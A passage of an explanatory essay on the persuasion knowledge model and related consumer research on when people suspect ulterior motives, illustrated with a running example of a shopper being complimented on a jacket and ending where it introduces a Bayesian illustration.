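# Persuasion knowledge and why trusted sources fail to trigger resistance

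## What persuasion knowledge is and how the model works

Persuasion knowledge is a person's beliefs about who tries to persuade, why, with which tactics, and how to respond. The idea comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) described how people develop these beliefs and use them to cope with advertising and selling. Scholars in advertising, psychology and many other fields have since adopted the idea, and Isaac and Calder (2025) write in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that the original article has grown in importance.

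A man tries on a jacket in a shop, and someone tells him it looks good on him. If a friend who came along says it, he will probably take it as the friend's opinion of the jacket. If the shop assistant says it, he may wonder whether she tells everyone that. The words are the same and could be true both times, but he has different ideas about what the speaker wants.

The assistant is the persuader (Friestad and Wright use the word "agent"), and the man she is trying to influence is the target. She has an ulterior motive if she pursues a goal other than the one her remark appears to serve. Here the compliment looks like friendly help with a choice, but she earns a commission when he buys. Recognition happens when he notices that the compliment is an attempt to influence him. Coping is whatever he then does to pursue his own goals, such as leaving with a jacket that fits at a price he can afford.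 He might ask the friend, look in the mirror again, or decide that the assistant has a good eye and buy the jacket. Resistance is only the coping that works against the message, such as doubting the compliment, silently arguing with it or refusing to buy.

A persuasion attempt can also fail without any resistance, as when the man leaves the jacket behind because his phone rang. In *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) distinguish motivated resistance from a lack of attitude change, which may occur because the message is clumsy or something else interferes with it.

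These roles don't depend on a person's job, either. The friend may be hungry and want the shopping to end, which is also an ulterior motive, and the assistant becomes a target when she goes to buy a car. People keep their knowledge when they switch between the two roles, according to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, which draw this point from the 1994 article.

### What each party knows

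In the model, the target has three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the thing under discussion, here the jacket. Knowledge of the persuader covers the character, competence and goals of this particular assistant or chain of shops. Persuasion knowledge is about persuasion in general. The persuader also has topic knowledge and persuasion knowledge, along with knowledge of the target.

| | What the customer knows | What the assistant knows |
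|---|---|---|
| The topic | How a jacket should fit, what wool costs, what he already owns | The stock, the fabrics, the margin on each jacket |
| The other party | This assistant, this chain and its reputation | This customer, his likely budget, what he looked at first |
| Persuasion | Assistants flatter, flattery puts people in a buying mood, a second opinion helps | A compliment works early on, too many put people off |

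*The influence of advertising on compulsive buying* describes persuasion knowledge as beliefs about marketers' goals and tactics, about how well those tactics work and whether they are appropriate, and about one's own goals and tactics in coping. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* adds beliefs about the psychological steps between a tactic and its effect, such as attention, emotion and trust. For example, a customer may believe, without ever having put it into words, that flattery improves people's mood and so makes them more likely to buy.

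The two parties meet in a persuasion episode, the model's term for the part of the persuader's behaviour that the target can observe. In the shop, this is the salesperson's compliment and smile. The customer cannot see what may have led to them, such as a training session in which a manager told the staff to compliment everyone who tries something on. The target uses his own knowledge to fill in this hidden part, so his idea of the attempt includes both the message and his guesses about how and why the persuader put it together.

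How much people rely on each body of knowledge depends on the others. According to Chen Xing's notes, people rely more on persuasion knowledge when they know little about the topic, for instance because the product is new. A customer who cannot tell a good jacket from a bad one has to decide whether to believe the sales assistant, while a tailor can mostly rely on his own judgment of the cut. According to the same notes, people try harder to form a view of the persuader when the persuader is unfamiliar, when a familiar one tries something new, or when the two will deal with each other again.

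Each episode also adds to what the target knows. He leaves the shop with an opinion about the jacket and perhaps one about the assistant, and he may have learned something about flattery. Over a lifetime, people pick up persuasion knowledge from such encounters, from watching others and from the culture around them. Fransen and colleagues report that it grows with age and exposure to marketing, although several studies have found elementary forms of it in young children. Adults keep learning too, because marketers keep introducing new tactics. Research findings about a tactic may therefore hold only until the public learns to recognize it.

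### The change of meaning

The model's central mechanism is what Friestad and Wright called the change-of-meaning principle. When a target comes to see an action as a persuasion tactic, he responds to it differently because it no longer means the same thing to him.

Suppose the man in the shop has never wondered why assistants compliment customers. He takes the remark as evidence that the jacket looks good on him, because the assistant sees dozens of jackets a day, and as evidence that she is friendly and frank. Then he overhears her say the same sentence to the next customer, whose jacket is two sizes too big. He learns that assistants use compliments as a tactic to sell.

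Once he believes this, he reinterprets the assistant's remark. He had taken it as her opinion, but now it looks like part of an attempt to sell him the jacket. Her friendliness may also start to look like a technique, and he may decide that she is insincere or just good at her job. He has lost one of his reasons for liking the jacket, and he may even wonder what is wrong with it if she has to use flattery to sell it.

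Some arithmetic, which is not part of the 1994 model, helps distinguish these reactions. Suppose the friend praises nine out of ten jackets that suit the man and three out of ten that do not. The friend's praise is then three times as likely if a jacket suits him, so it triples the odds that this one does. An assistant who praises every jacket leaves the odds unchanged. If he has understood her tactic correctly, he should ignore her praise and judge the jacket by how it looks in the mirror. To rate the jacket lower because she praised it, he would need an additional belief, for example that the shop tells its staff to praise whatever is not selling. Ignoring her praise and counting it against the jacket would both show up in an experiment as a lower rating, though only the first is a plain discount for uninformative praise.

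The new meaning can spread. Fransen and colleagues cite an argument that people may generalise a negative response from one instance to others, until they hold a stereotype, such as the belief that all advertising is untruthful. The man would then doubt assistants he has never met, including honest ones.

Leaving something out can also be a tactic. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, describe a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp lacks a sanitary inspection grade. A reader who isn't thinking about tactics may assume an oversight or a glitch, while one who knows why a business might withhold a grade may see the omission as sinister without anyone pointing it out.

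Gurney and colleagues then tested whether the form of a message affects how people interpret information missing from it. Participants imagined choosing a restaurant for dinner with friends and rated their interest in eating there. Some saw a modified Yelp screenshot, while others heard a recorded phone conversation between a customer and a restaurant host. A second experiment replaced the host with the Google Assistant, a voice-operated helper, and added written chats and scripts because people tend to remember what they hear better than what they read. A third replaced the restaurant with a dog-walker. When the missing information came up in conversation, participants rated the restaurant or service lower and were more likely to recall that something was missing. The researchers attribute this to participants' intuitions about why the information was absent. This result is consistent with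 the change of meaning, and the written versions make it harder to attribute the result to hearing alone. However, participants were imagining these choices rather than making real ones.

### Coping without resisting, and knowledge left idle

The persuasion knowledge model covers more than scepticism. Coping serves the target's own goals, which, according to Chen Xing's notes, include forming a sound opinion of the product and of the persuader, and becoming better at dealing with persuasion. None of these goals requires the target to reject the message. A man who wants a jacket and sees that the shop assistant wants to sell him one may find that their goals are compatible.

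Gurney and colleagues similarly note that people may be more open to information when they think a business is trying to help them reach their goals, and more sceptical when they think it puts its own goals first. Recognising a tactic can even make people think better of the persuader, because they judge tactics by how effective and appropriate they seem. A customer who has heard many sales pitches may appreciate a skilful and respectful one. Experiments are needed to establish whether recognising a tactic usually makes it less persuasive, and by how much, because the model alone can't answer this.

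Persuasion knowledge consists of beliefs, and the model does not require them to be true. The assistant in the example may really have liked the jacket. If she did, a target who discounts her remark has used his persuasion knowledge to dismiss good advice. The change of meaning follows the same steps whether his inference is right or wrong.

People also fail to use knowledge they have. In the economic theory of unravelling, buyers always use what they know when a seller withholds information. As Gurney and colleagues describe it, a buyer who finds a quality grade missing first assumes it is average. She then reasons that a seller with a better-than-average grade would have shown it, so she lowers her estimate to the average of the bottom half. She repeats this step until she assumes the worst. If grades are spread evenly from 0 to 100, her estimates fall from 50 to 25 to 12.5 and so on towards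 zero.

Most of the evidence suggests that people do not reason this way in practice. Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, which ought to make audiences suspicious. Gurney and colleagues describe an analysis by Brown and coauthors, who found that such films did significantly better at the box office than films of similar quality that critics had reviewed in advance. Box-office figures do not show whether filmgoers had no idea why a studio would avoid critics, or could have worked it out but did not stop to think. Other research on missing information is more useful on this point, because it suggests that people who do not reason this way spontaneously can do so after a prompt, even one as slight as a list that puts the most important information first. Such a prompt does not explain why sellers withhold information, so the people who respond to it must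 already have been able to draw the inference.

Friestad and Wright's model needs an account of what triggers persuasion knowledge. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) proposed in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* that consumers use it when they infer that a salesperson's behaviour may have a persuasion motive.

### Earlier persuasion research and reactance

Before 1994, researchers mostly studied persuasion from the persuader's point of view. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale, who began their work during the Second World War, varied the source, the message and the audience to see which combinations changed attitudes. In the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model distinguished two routes to attitude change. People who are able and motivated to think weigh the arguments, while others rely on simpler cues, such as an attractive speaker. Both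 approaches help researchers understand which of a salesperson's compliments work on which customers, but they give little attention to what customers themselves believe about why salespeople compliment them.

Friestad and Wright pointed out that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and about how to cope with them. Older theories treated an attractive speaker as a cue that acts on the target, but in their model the target may also have a view on why advertisers hire attractive speakers. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* describes this change as a shift in focus from the design of the message to the person who receives it. It also notes that studies of how people form impressions of others have typically used sources that only mean to inform. Their results may not apply to a source that people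 suspect of selling something.

Friestad and Wright's model built partly on earlier work. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems treat it as an extension of Wright's 1986 "schemer schema", his name for consumers' sceptical ideas about marketers' attempts to persuade them. Psychologists had also long studied counterarguing and forewarning, in which an experimenter tells people beforehand that a persuasive message is coming. Fransen and colleagues report that a warning works better when some time passes before the message, because people can use that time to prepare counterarguments. Friestad and Wright added an account of the knowledge behind such reactions, how people acquire it, and the goals other than resistance that it serves.

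In their review, Fransen and colleagues place persuasion knowledge among the ways of contesting a message. A target can contest the content by arguing back, the source by questioning its credibility, or the strategy by objecting to the tactic. They link contesting mainly to concern about deception. The other two motives they list for resisting are reluctance to change and a threat to freedom.

The idea of a threat to freedom comes from a separate theory, psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance. Brehm held that people value their autonomy and are driven to restore it when they feel someone is taking a choice away from them. They may resist even advice that is in their interest or that they already agreed with, and sometimes they do the opposite of what the message urged. The usual signs of reactance are anger and counterarguing together.

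A speaker can provoke reactance without an ulterior motive, as a friend with nothing to gain may do by announcing "you have to buy that jacket." The assistant's soft compliment may not threaten the customer's freedom, but the customer may still disbelieve it after thinking of the assistant's commission. A pushy sales pitch can set off both reactions at once, so counterarguing after a pitch does not by itself show whether the target recognized a tactic or disliked the pressure.

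### From suspicion to coping

The model has four steps. The target first suspects that the speaker has a motive beyond the apparent one, then recognises the remark as an attempt to influence him. Next, he understands what the persuader wants him to believe or do, and finally he copes with the attempt.

In the shop, these steps may take a second in total, and they don't always happen in that order. Recognizing a very familiar tactic can prompt the thought of a motive, rather than the reverse, and Fransen and colleagues mention research in which people used persuasion knowledge automatically and without awareness. An outsider can also supply a step, as when the word "advertisement" above an article helps a reader recognize an ad he would have missed alone. The order still helps show where resistance breaks down, because a target who misses an early step has no reason to go on to the next.

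A person can recognise a persuasion tactic and still mistake its purpose. Suppose the assistant praises the jacket to get the man to the till, where she will offer him the shop's credit card, which earns her more than the jacket does. He knows that she is selling and recognises the compliment as a tactic, but he thinks its purpose is to sell the jacket. He bargains hard over the jacket, then signs up for the card.

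The process can also fail at the start. Suppose the shop gives the friend a voucher for every paying customer the friend brings in. The man knows about commissions, flattery and referral schemes, and he would have doubted the same compliment from the assistant. But because it comes from his friend, he doesn't think of any of this. He fully believes the praise and buys the jacket.

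## When people suspect a motive and when they do not

The man whose friend stood to earn a voucher knew about commissions and flattery but did not use that knowledge. Friestad and Wright had described persuasion knowledge as ready for use. Campbell and Kirmani doubted that it is always ready, and drew on psychological research into how people explain one another's behaviour to work out when people use it.

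In their account, people judge a speaker in two stages. The first, characterization, is a quick impression that forms without effort. For example, the assistant said something kind, so the listener assumes she is kind. In the second, correction, the listener considers whether the situation could explain the remark and adjusts the impression accordingly. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, people use persuasion knowledge during correction, which takes effort.

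While answering the assistant and checking the sleeves, the customer also has to think of a reason for her remark other than the jacket and decide how much less sincere that makes her. If he has no attention to spare, he stops at his first impression. So when that impression is pleasant, distraction makes him too trusting.

Whether a person gets as far as making a correction depends on cognitive capacity, the attention he has free for thinking, and on the accessibility of the motive, meaning how readily it comes to mind. The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* say that accessibility depends on what people expect, how strongly they associate a situation with such motives, and how often and how recently they have thought of them. Chen Xing's examples are a used-car lot, where everyone thinks of sales motives at once, and a coffee shop, where few customers look for one when the barista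 praises their order.

### Flattery before and after a sale

Campbell and Kirmani tested this account with a salesperson who flatters a customer either before or after a purchase. The motive is easier to think of before the purchase, when the salesperson still has something to gain. They also varied how much attention participants had to spare by making each one either the target, who is busy dealing with the salesperson, or an observer, who only has to watch the exchange. Participants then judged how sincere the salesperson was.

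The effect of being busy depended on how obvious the motive was. When the flattery came before the purchase, both targets and observers used their persuasion knowledge and found the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterwards, targets found her more sincere than observers did. These differences matched differences in participants' suspicious thoughts and their inferences about an intent to persuade, as the two-stage account predicts.

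The jacket shop example can cover each combination. A man with two sizes over his arm has a meeting in twenty minutes. A woman waiting for her sister sits on a bench nearby with nothing to do but watch. The assistant tells the man that the jacket looks good on him, either while he is deciding or just after he has paid.

| | The man buying the jacket (busy) | The woman on the bench (attention free) |
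|---|---|---|
| While he is deciding (motive obvious) | The sale is still open, so he thinks of the commission with little effort. He doubts the compliment. | She thinks of the commission too. She doubts the compliment about as much as he does. |
| After he has paid (motive less obvious) | Nothing reminds him of a motive, and he is looking for his phone. He takes the compliment as sincere. | She has time to wonder why the assistant is still flattering him, and thinks of returns and repeat customers. She doubts the compliment. |

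A customer takes a seller's compliment at face value only when he is busy and has already paid. An obvious motive makes him suspicious even when he is busy, and he can also suspect a less obvious one if he has attention to spare.

The two roles differ in more than attention, however. The compliment is about the man, and he may want to believe it. The woman is not buying a jacket, and *Literature Review Note* objects that observers may over-interpret a salesperson's behaviour because they don't care about the purchase. Either difference could produce the same pattern even if neither person were short of attention.

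Campbell and Kirmani also used priming, which means bringing an idea to mind beforehand in an unrelated context. According to Chen Xing's notes, busy targets made more use of their persuasion knowledge after they had been primed to think of persuasion motives. This counts against the simplest version of the wishful explanation, since a reminder does not make a compliment less pleasant. Priming ideas unrelated to persuasion could stop even unoccupied observers from becoming suspicious, so spare attention helps people notice a motive only if the idea of one comes to mind.

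Reminding people of motives made them suspicious, but reminding them of persuasion tactics in general did not. Asking what the other person stands to gain may therefore protect a customer more than knowing many sales tricks.

Priming can exaggerate suspicion, though. In three experiments with more than 2,500 participants, *Priming skepticism* compared reminders that cover only the sceptical side of persuasion knowledge with balanced ones that also mention good motives. The two kinds could differ in how sceptical they made people. A reminder that mentions only selfish motives may therefore suggest a conclusion to participants as well as prompt them to think.

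### What correction leaves behind

A first impression can persist after someone has corrected it. HKUST (2010) summarises research by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta on leaflets in which a store flattered its readers. Of the participants who chose between coupons immediately after viewing the leaflet, 54 per cent took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80 per cent of those who chose after a delay. The researchers treated the delayed choice as a sign of implicit, or automatic, attitudes. When participants read that the store had high prices or a narrow range, their stated opinion of it fell but their implicit attitude did not.

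The effect was weaker in people who had first written about one of their own good qualities. Scientific American adds that self-criticism made it stronger, and concludes that knowing the flattery is insincere may not be enough to prevent the effect. Participants may have taken less care over a coupon than they would over a jacket. Still, the 26-point gap suggests that a customer can recognize a compliment in the shop as insincere and go back a week later with a vague liking for the place.

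The first impression can also be negative. Chan and Sengupta studied people who overhear a salesperson flattering another customer after a purchase (HKUST, 2016). According to NTU's *Flattery will get you everything*, participants who answered under time pressure reacted negatively, which the researchers attributed to envy. Those with as much time as they wanted tended to judge the salesperson favourably, because the compliment seemed sincere. More thought led to more trust, the opposite of what happens when a busy customer believes a compliment and later sees through it.

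### Distrust that goes too far

Main, Dahl and Darke (2007), in *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion*, found that customers often do not trust a salesperson even when the salesperson has nothing to gain. This suggests that people can suspect others without first working out a motive. They call this the sinister attribution error, a term they take from research on distrust between people in groups and organisations. Kramer (1994), in *Sinister Attribution Error*, discusses irrational distrust as an exaggerated tendency to distrust others in advance, which can arise even when nothing in a person's experience justifies it.

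Main, Dahl and Darke sold sunglasses to 102 students from a kiosk in a student union. The clerks told some buyers before the purchase that the glasses looked good on them, told others the same thing after the purchase, and only chatted with the rest. Everyone then answered questions about the clerk's trustworthiness. Lorraine Chan (2006), in *Christmas Clerks Beware*, quotes Dahl as saying that buyers distrusted the clerk even when the compliment obviously served no sales motive.

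The research goes back to Main's (2004) doctoral thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*. Participants first read written scenarios. Those who imagined being flattered before a purchase allowed correctly for the motive, while those who imagined it afterwards reacted more negatively than the situation warranted. In a real shop, customers distinguished even less between flattery before and after a purchase, and responded simply to whether the clerk had flattered them.

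Whether the distrust is warranted depends on whether the clerk has anything to gain after payment. She may still want to prevent a return or win a repeat customer, in which case some of the distrust is reasonable. In another of Main's field experiments, the clerk said something negative before the flattery, and customers responded only slightly better. That result is harder to explain this way, because a clerk who is willing to criticise isn't praising everything, so her praise ought to carry more weight.

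These results are compatible with Campbell and Kirmani's finding about flattery after a purchase because the two teams made different comparisons. Campbell and Kirmani found that customers were less suspicious than onlookers, while Main, Dahl and Darke found that customers the clerk had flattered were more suspicious than customers she had not flattered.

The kiosk study gives reason to doubt that all suspicion takes effort. Main, Dahl and Darke concluded that people use two types of processing when they judge whether to trust a salesperson, and their title names both a deliberate and an automatic basis for suspicion. After enough encounters with sales staff, shoppers may think "she's selling" as they form their first impression. Many shoppers probably start out suspicious. In a 2003 survey that Chan cites, 10 per cent of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 33 per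 cent for car mechanics and 9 per cent for national politicians.

Distrusting the clerk is not the same as refusing to buy. Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, and Chan both write that such flattery probably does little to secure a sale. However, the participants at the kiosk filled in their questionnaires after buying sunglasses, so their answers can't show how many sales flattery won or lost.

Sales experience seems to help people tell when someone has an ulterior motive and when they don't. Main, Guo and White (2019), in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*, had a man offer unfamiliar chocolates to passers-by near the entrance of a business school. He introduced himself as either a consultant for the chocolate company or a student research assistant. Among the 84 participants, those who had worked in sales stayed an average of 3.69 minutes with the student and 2.83 with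 the consultant. Those who had never worked in sales stayed 3.10 minutes with the student and 3.13 with the consultant.

Main and colleagues interpret the inexperienced group's equal times as defensiveness towards anyone who seems to be selling. But if these people had treated both men as salesmen, they would probably have left about as early as the experienced group left the consultant. Their times fall between the experienced group's times for the two men, so it seems more likely that they did not notice who was speaking. People who choose sales jobs may also differ from others in ways unrelated to the job.

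In *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, Khon, Johnson and Hang (2020) report from five studies that consumers who are more motivated to make sense of their surroundings detect persuasion both where it exists and where it does not. Greater ability to make sense of things, by contrast, was associated with more accurate beliefs.

### Vigilance when the cues are unclear

A person's frame of mind can determine how they interpret an unclear cue. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, compared a promotion focus, in which people think of their goals as hopes and look for ways to gain, with a prevention focus, in which people think of their goals as duties and try to avoid losses and mistakes. To induce one or the other, the researchers asked 129 undergraduates to list either their past and current hopes or their past and current duties.

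The students then read an advertisement for a digital camera called Calan, which reported that consumers in a study had rated Calan's pictures better than its competitors'. The source was either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or the company itself, and the ad either named the competitors or mentioned only "the leading brand". The unnamed brand is an ambiguous cue because the name may have been left out innocently or to hide a mediocre rival. The students rated the brand from 1 to 7.

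| Claim in the advertisement | Cue to manipulation | Rating after listing hopes | Rating after listing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent study, named competitors | Weak | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Independent study, unnamed competitor | Moderate | 4.41 | 3.23 |
| Company's own study, unnamed competitor | Strong | 2.89 | 3.21 |

The students' frame of mind mattered only for the moderate cue. Those who had listed duties responded to it much as they did to the company's own study, while those who had listed hopes hardly reacted. The duties group also wrote down more suspicious thoughts about the moderate version, such as asking which leading brand the ad meant. They averaged 1.00 such thoughts, compared with 0.17 in the hopes group. They did not report more involvement or have reliably more thoughts overall. Kirmani and Zhu conclude that vigilance changes the direction of people's thinking, whereas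 Campbell and Kirmani had looked at how much thinking people can do.

Each group in this experiment had only 20 to 23 students, and the key interaction barely reached statistical significance. A second experiment, with 82 students and only the ambiguous ad, makes the result more convincing. Among students who were not reminded of deception, the ratings were 3.55 after hopes and 2.03 after duties. Other students first read a short news article about a semiconductor company whose chief executive had invented its profits. Their ratings were 2.42 after hopes and 2.46 after duties, so an article unrelated to cameras or advertising made the hopeful students about as wary as the dutiful ones.

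Kirmani and Zhu also asked participants how manipulative the claim was and how offensive they found manipulation in general. Wary participants were more likely to see manipulation in the claim, but they did not find manipulation more offensive than other participants did.

In a third experiment, 115 students judged six claims about the camera. Both the duties exercise and the fraud article made ambiguous claims, such as "Calan's better than the rest", seem more manipulative. Neither had a reliable effect on judgments of plain claims, such as the camera's resolution and zoom, which left less room for suspicion. All three experiments induced vigilance just before the test, so they do not show how often people are vigilant when they see an ordinary ad.

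A deceptive ad can leave people wary of advertising. Ray describes research by Darke and Robin Ritchie in which people who had seen one responded less favorably to later ads, including those from other companies, and the effect was still present 24 hours later.

### Questions that nobody takes for persuasion

A survey question is much harder to recognise as a source of persuasion than a salesperson or an advertisement, but it can also influence people. *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) describes a 1980 study by the psychologist Sherman. In that study, 4 per cent of a control group agreed to volunteer three hours to a cancer charity, compared with 31 per cent of people who had earlier been asked to predict whether they would volunteer. Researchers call this the mere-measurement effect.

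Williams and colleagues suspected that asking people about their intentions influences them because they don't see the question as an attempt at influence, and so don't correct for it. They asked marketing students how likely they were to floss their teeth, or to eat fatty foods, in the next week. Some students saw the question alone. Others also saw a small tag naming a sponsor, either a professional body such as the American Dental Association or an organisation with something to sell, such as a fictitious association of dental product manufacturers. A separate group rated how obvious the persuasive intent was on a scale from 1 to 7, giving averages of 2.43 for the question alone, 3.20 with the professional body and 5.89 with the self-interested sponsor.

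A week later, students who had not answered the flossing question reported flossing 6.41 times. Those who had seen the question alone reported 10.00 times, compared with 8.30 for those who had seen it with the professional body's name and 1.75 for those who had seen it with the manufacturers' name. The results for fatty foods were partly similar. Students reported eating them 4.33 times without the question, 1.95 times with the question alone and 2.85 times with the American Medical Association as sponsor. When the sponsor was a fictitious fruit growers' association, they reported 3.74 times, which did not differ reliably from the group that had not answered the question.

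Naming the fruit growers as the sponsor thus roughly cancelled the effect of the question, as if students had simply disregarded it. Naming the manufacturers had a much larger effect and, if the reports are accurate, made students floss less than they otherwise would have because a company wanted them to floss. A drop that large after one line of text needs replication. Students reported their own flossing, so some may have understated it to spite the sponsor.

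In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues found that people who saw persuasive intent in a question adjusted their behaviour only if they had enough free attention. In Campbell and Kirmani's study, however, even busy customers doubted flattery before a sale, perhaps because a salesperson waiting for an answer is harder to overlook than a sponsor's name. In a later experiment, teaching participants that such questions can influence them reduced that influence.

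The participants were studying marketing, so they presumably knew more about persuasion than most people. That knowledge did not protect them from the plain question, because the question gave them no reason to use it. Similarly, the customer who has just paid has no cue to a motive and no attention to spare for finding one, so he believes the compliment however much he knows about flattery.

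## How trust in a source lowers suspicion and scrutiny

The man who bought a jacket on his friend's word never looked for a motive, because he trusted his friend. Trust can change how a listener explains a message, so that he takes a friend's praise as a report about the jacket and looks for no other cause. It can also reduce scrutiny, the effort he puts into judging the friend's reasons. Either effect can occur without the other, so he may be sure that his friend is honest and still check the jacket's seams.

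Trust here means trustworthiness, the belief that a source will honestly report what it knows. Expertise is the separate belief that the source knows the facts. Researchers often combine the two as credibility, which *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) describes as a source's perceived willingness and capability to give reliable information. A shopper might expect a more honest opinion of a jacket from a friend who knows nothing about tailoring than from the expert tailor selling it.

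### Why the speaker said it

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed that persuasion depends on how listeners explain why a speaker made a claim. The reason may be the facts, the speaker's background or the pressures of the situation. If the speaker's background would have led him to make the claim anyway, the listener is less sure that the facts prompted it and is less persuaded. If the claim goes against whatever might have biased the speaker, the facts are the most plausible explanation.

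Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished two biases that a listener might suspect. A speaker with a reporting bias is unwilling to say what he really knows or thinks. A speaker with a knowledge bias says what he thinks, but his view of the facts is distorted, perhaps because he has heard only one side.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how the three researchers tested this. Participants read about a small town whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers worded the description so that participants started out neutral. A lawyer running for mayor then argued for the environmental side in a campaign speech.

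To suggest a knowledge bias, the researchers told some participants that the lawyer had worked with environmental interests and others that he had worked with industry. To suggest a reporting bias, they varied his audience, which was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. A candidate who praises clean rivers to environmentalists may only want their votes.

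The speech was less persuasive when the lawyer's background or audience could explain his position. Participants thought he was insincere when he told an audience what it wanted to hear. When his position matched his background, they thought he was sincere but had a skewed view of the facts.

The friend with the voucher has a reporting bias, since he may praise a jacket he doesn't much like. A friend who has worn the same brand for twenty years and never tried another has a knowledge bias. The man's trust in his friend's honesty is a reason to stop worrying about a reporting bias, but not about a knowledge bias. Looking for ulterior motives wouldn't reveal the knowledge bias either, because the loyal customer has no ulterior motive.

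### Overheard remarks and speakers who argue against their own interest

If people explain messages in this way, a speaker should be more persuasive when the listener can't think of a reason for him to mislead anyone, such as when his remark doesn't seem to be meant for the listener. Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger tested this in 1962 by having people listen to a conversation. Some believed that the speakers didn't know anyone was listening, and others believed that they did. The conversation persuaded the first group more, at least on topics that mattered to them. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, one way to appear trustworthy is to speak to people who don't realise that they are the target.

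In terms of the persuasion knowledge model, an overheard remark keeps the listener from recognizing persuasion because he sees no attempt to influence him. A shop assistant could exploit this by praising a jacket to a colleague within a customer's hearing. The technique can fail, however, as Brock and Becker (1965) reported in *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda*.

A speaker can also seem honest by arguing against his own interest. In a 1966 study by Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal had little influence when he called for more lenient courts, but was about as persuasive as a respected official when he called for tougher ones. Readers could easily think of a motive for a criminal to want lenient courts, but not for him to want tougher ones.

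Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, measured how much trust people gain by arguing against their own interest. Sixty-six students read the opening of an essay about who should receive a university scholarship. The writer, a finalist called Bill Johnston, recommended either himself or another finalist, David Matthews. On a scale from -3 to +3, students rated his trustworthiness at 0.83 when he recommended himself and 1.86 when he recommended Matthews. When students explained his choice in their own words, 39 per cent of those who had read his recommendation of Matthews mentioned selflessness, and none of the others did.

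In other versions the scholarship was for a group, and Johnston, who was Black and whose parents had not attended the university, recommended either minority students or the children of alumni. Recommending the children of alumni surprised readers but earned him no extra trust. His ratings were 0.87 when he favoured them and 1.36 when he favoured minority students, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a person who argues against his own group can seem disloyal as well as unselfish. So an unexpected position earns a speaker more trust only if listeners can attribute it to honesty.

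### Who examines the arguments

A listener who trusts a speaker may also pay less attention to the speaker's reasons. To test this, researchers give some people strong arguments for a proposal and others weak ones. People who examine the arguments should like the proposal more if they read the strong ones. If strong and weak arguments produce nearly the same opinion, the readers probably didn't examine them closely.

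Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, tested whether people scrutinize arguments less when they can assume that the speaker is truthful. As Petty and colleagues describe one of the experiments, Priester and Petty varied the quality of the arguments and whether the speaker took the expected position. Participants placed more trust in a speaker who took the unexpected position, and the quality of that speaker's arguments had less effect on their opinions.

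Trust reduced scrutiny most clearly among people low in need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking things through. They examined the arguments when they had reason to doubt the speaker and otherwise largely took his word. People who enjoy thinking examined the arguments in both cases.

Priester and Petty applied the idea to advertising in 2003, in *The Influence of Spokesperson Trustworthiness on Message Elaboration, Attitude Strength, and Advertising Effectiveness*. They varied the endorser's trustworthiness while keeping expertise high, and again found that people thought harder about the message when they distrusted the endorser. Trust therefore helps a persuader most when his arguments are weak. A distrusted speaker with a good case may lose less than he would expect, because his listeners notice how good it is.

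Wood had found signs of the same tendency earlier. In her experiment, 288 students with a view on restricting pornography on campus read an interview with a student, Jim H., who argued for the opposite view. Some had learned beforehand that he was strongly for or against free speech, so that his position on pornography either matched his outlook or went against it. When his position went against his outlook, the students thought him less biased, attributed his position more to factual evidence, and remembered fewer of his arguments. In this group, the less biased a student thought Jim was, the fewer arguments the student recalled.

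These results are weaker evidence than Priester and Petty's, because someone can weigh an argument carefully and then forget it, or remember one without having judged it. The effect on opinions in Wood's study was also only marginally significant, and her thesis is inconsistent about its direction. According to the results section, students changed their minds more when Jim's position matched his outlook, but according to the discussion, they did so when it didn't match.

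Wood notes that Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite effect on recall in 1975, when people remembered more arguments from a speaker who took an unexpected position. She suggests that their topics, which included the job market the students would face, mattered more to participants than pornography on campus did.

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) supports the idea that listeners' stake in a topic affects how much they rely on the speaker. In the study, 207 students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. Students who expected to discuss the proposal later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, whether or not they liked him. Those who expected to discuss something else were more persuaded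 if they liked him, regardless of the number of arguments. Chaiken varied likability rather than trustworthiness, but she suggests that people apply similar rules of thumb to both, for example that trustworthy people usually say what they think.

People may still scrutinize a trusted source if something about it surprises them. In a second experiment, Petty and colleagues showed 288 students a proposal to waive tuition fees for students who did service work for the university. The strong arguments included more money to recruit outstanding professors, and the weak ones included money for paint and shrubbery. The students distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments when the writer argued for a group other than his own. *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion* reports two experiments in which people scrutinized a message more when its source combined traits they didn't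 expect to find together. The experiments used combinations of expertise with likability or honesty. A friend who praises a jacket as usual gives the man no such reason to look more closely.

### When low suspicion is reasonable

The man doubted the assistant but not his friend, although both spoke the same words and both stood to gain. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, shows when this difference in suspicion makes sense. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

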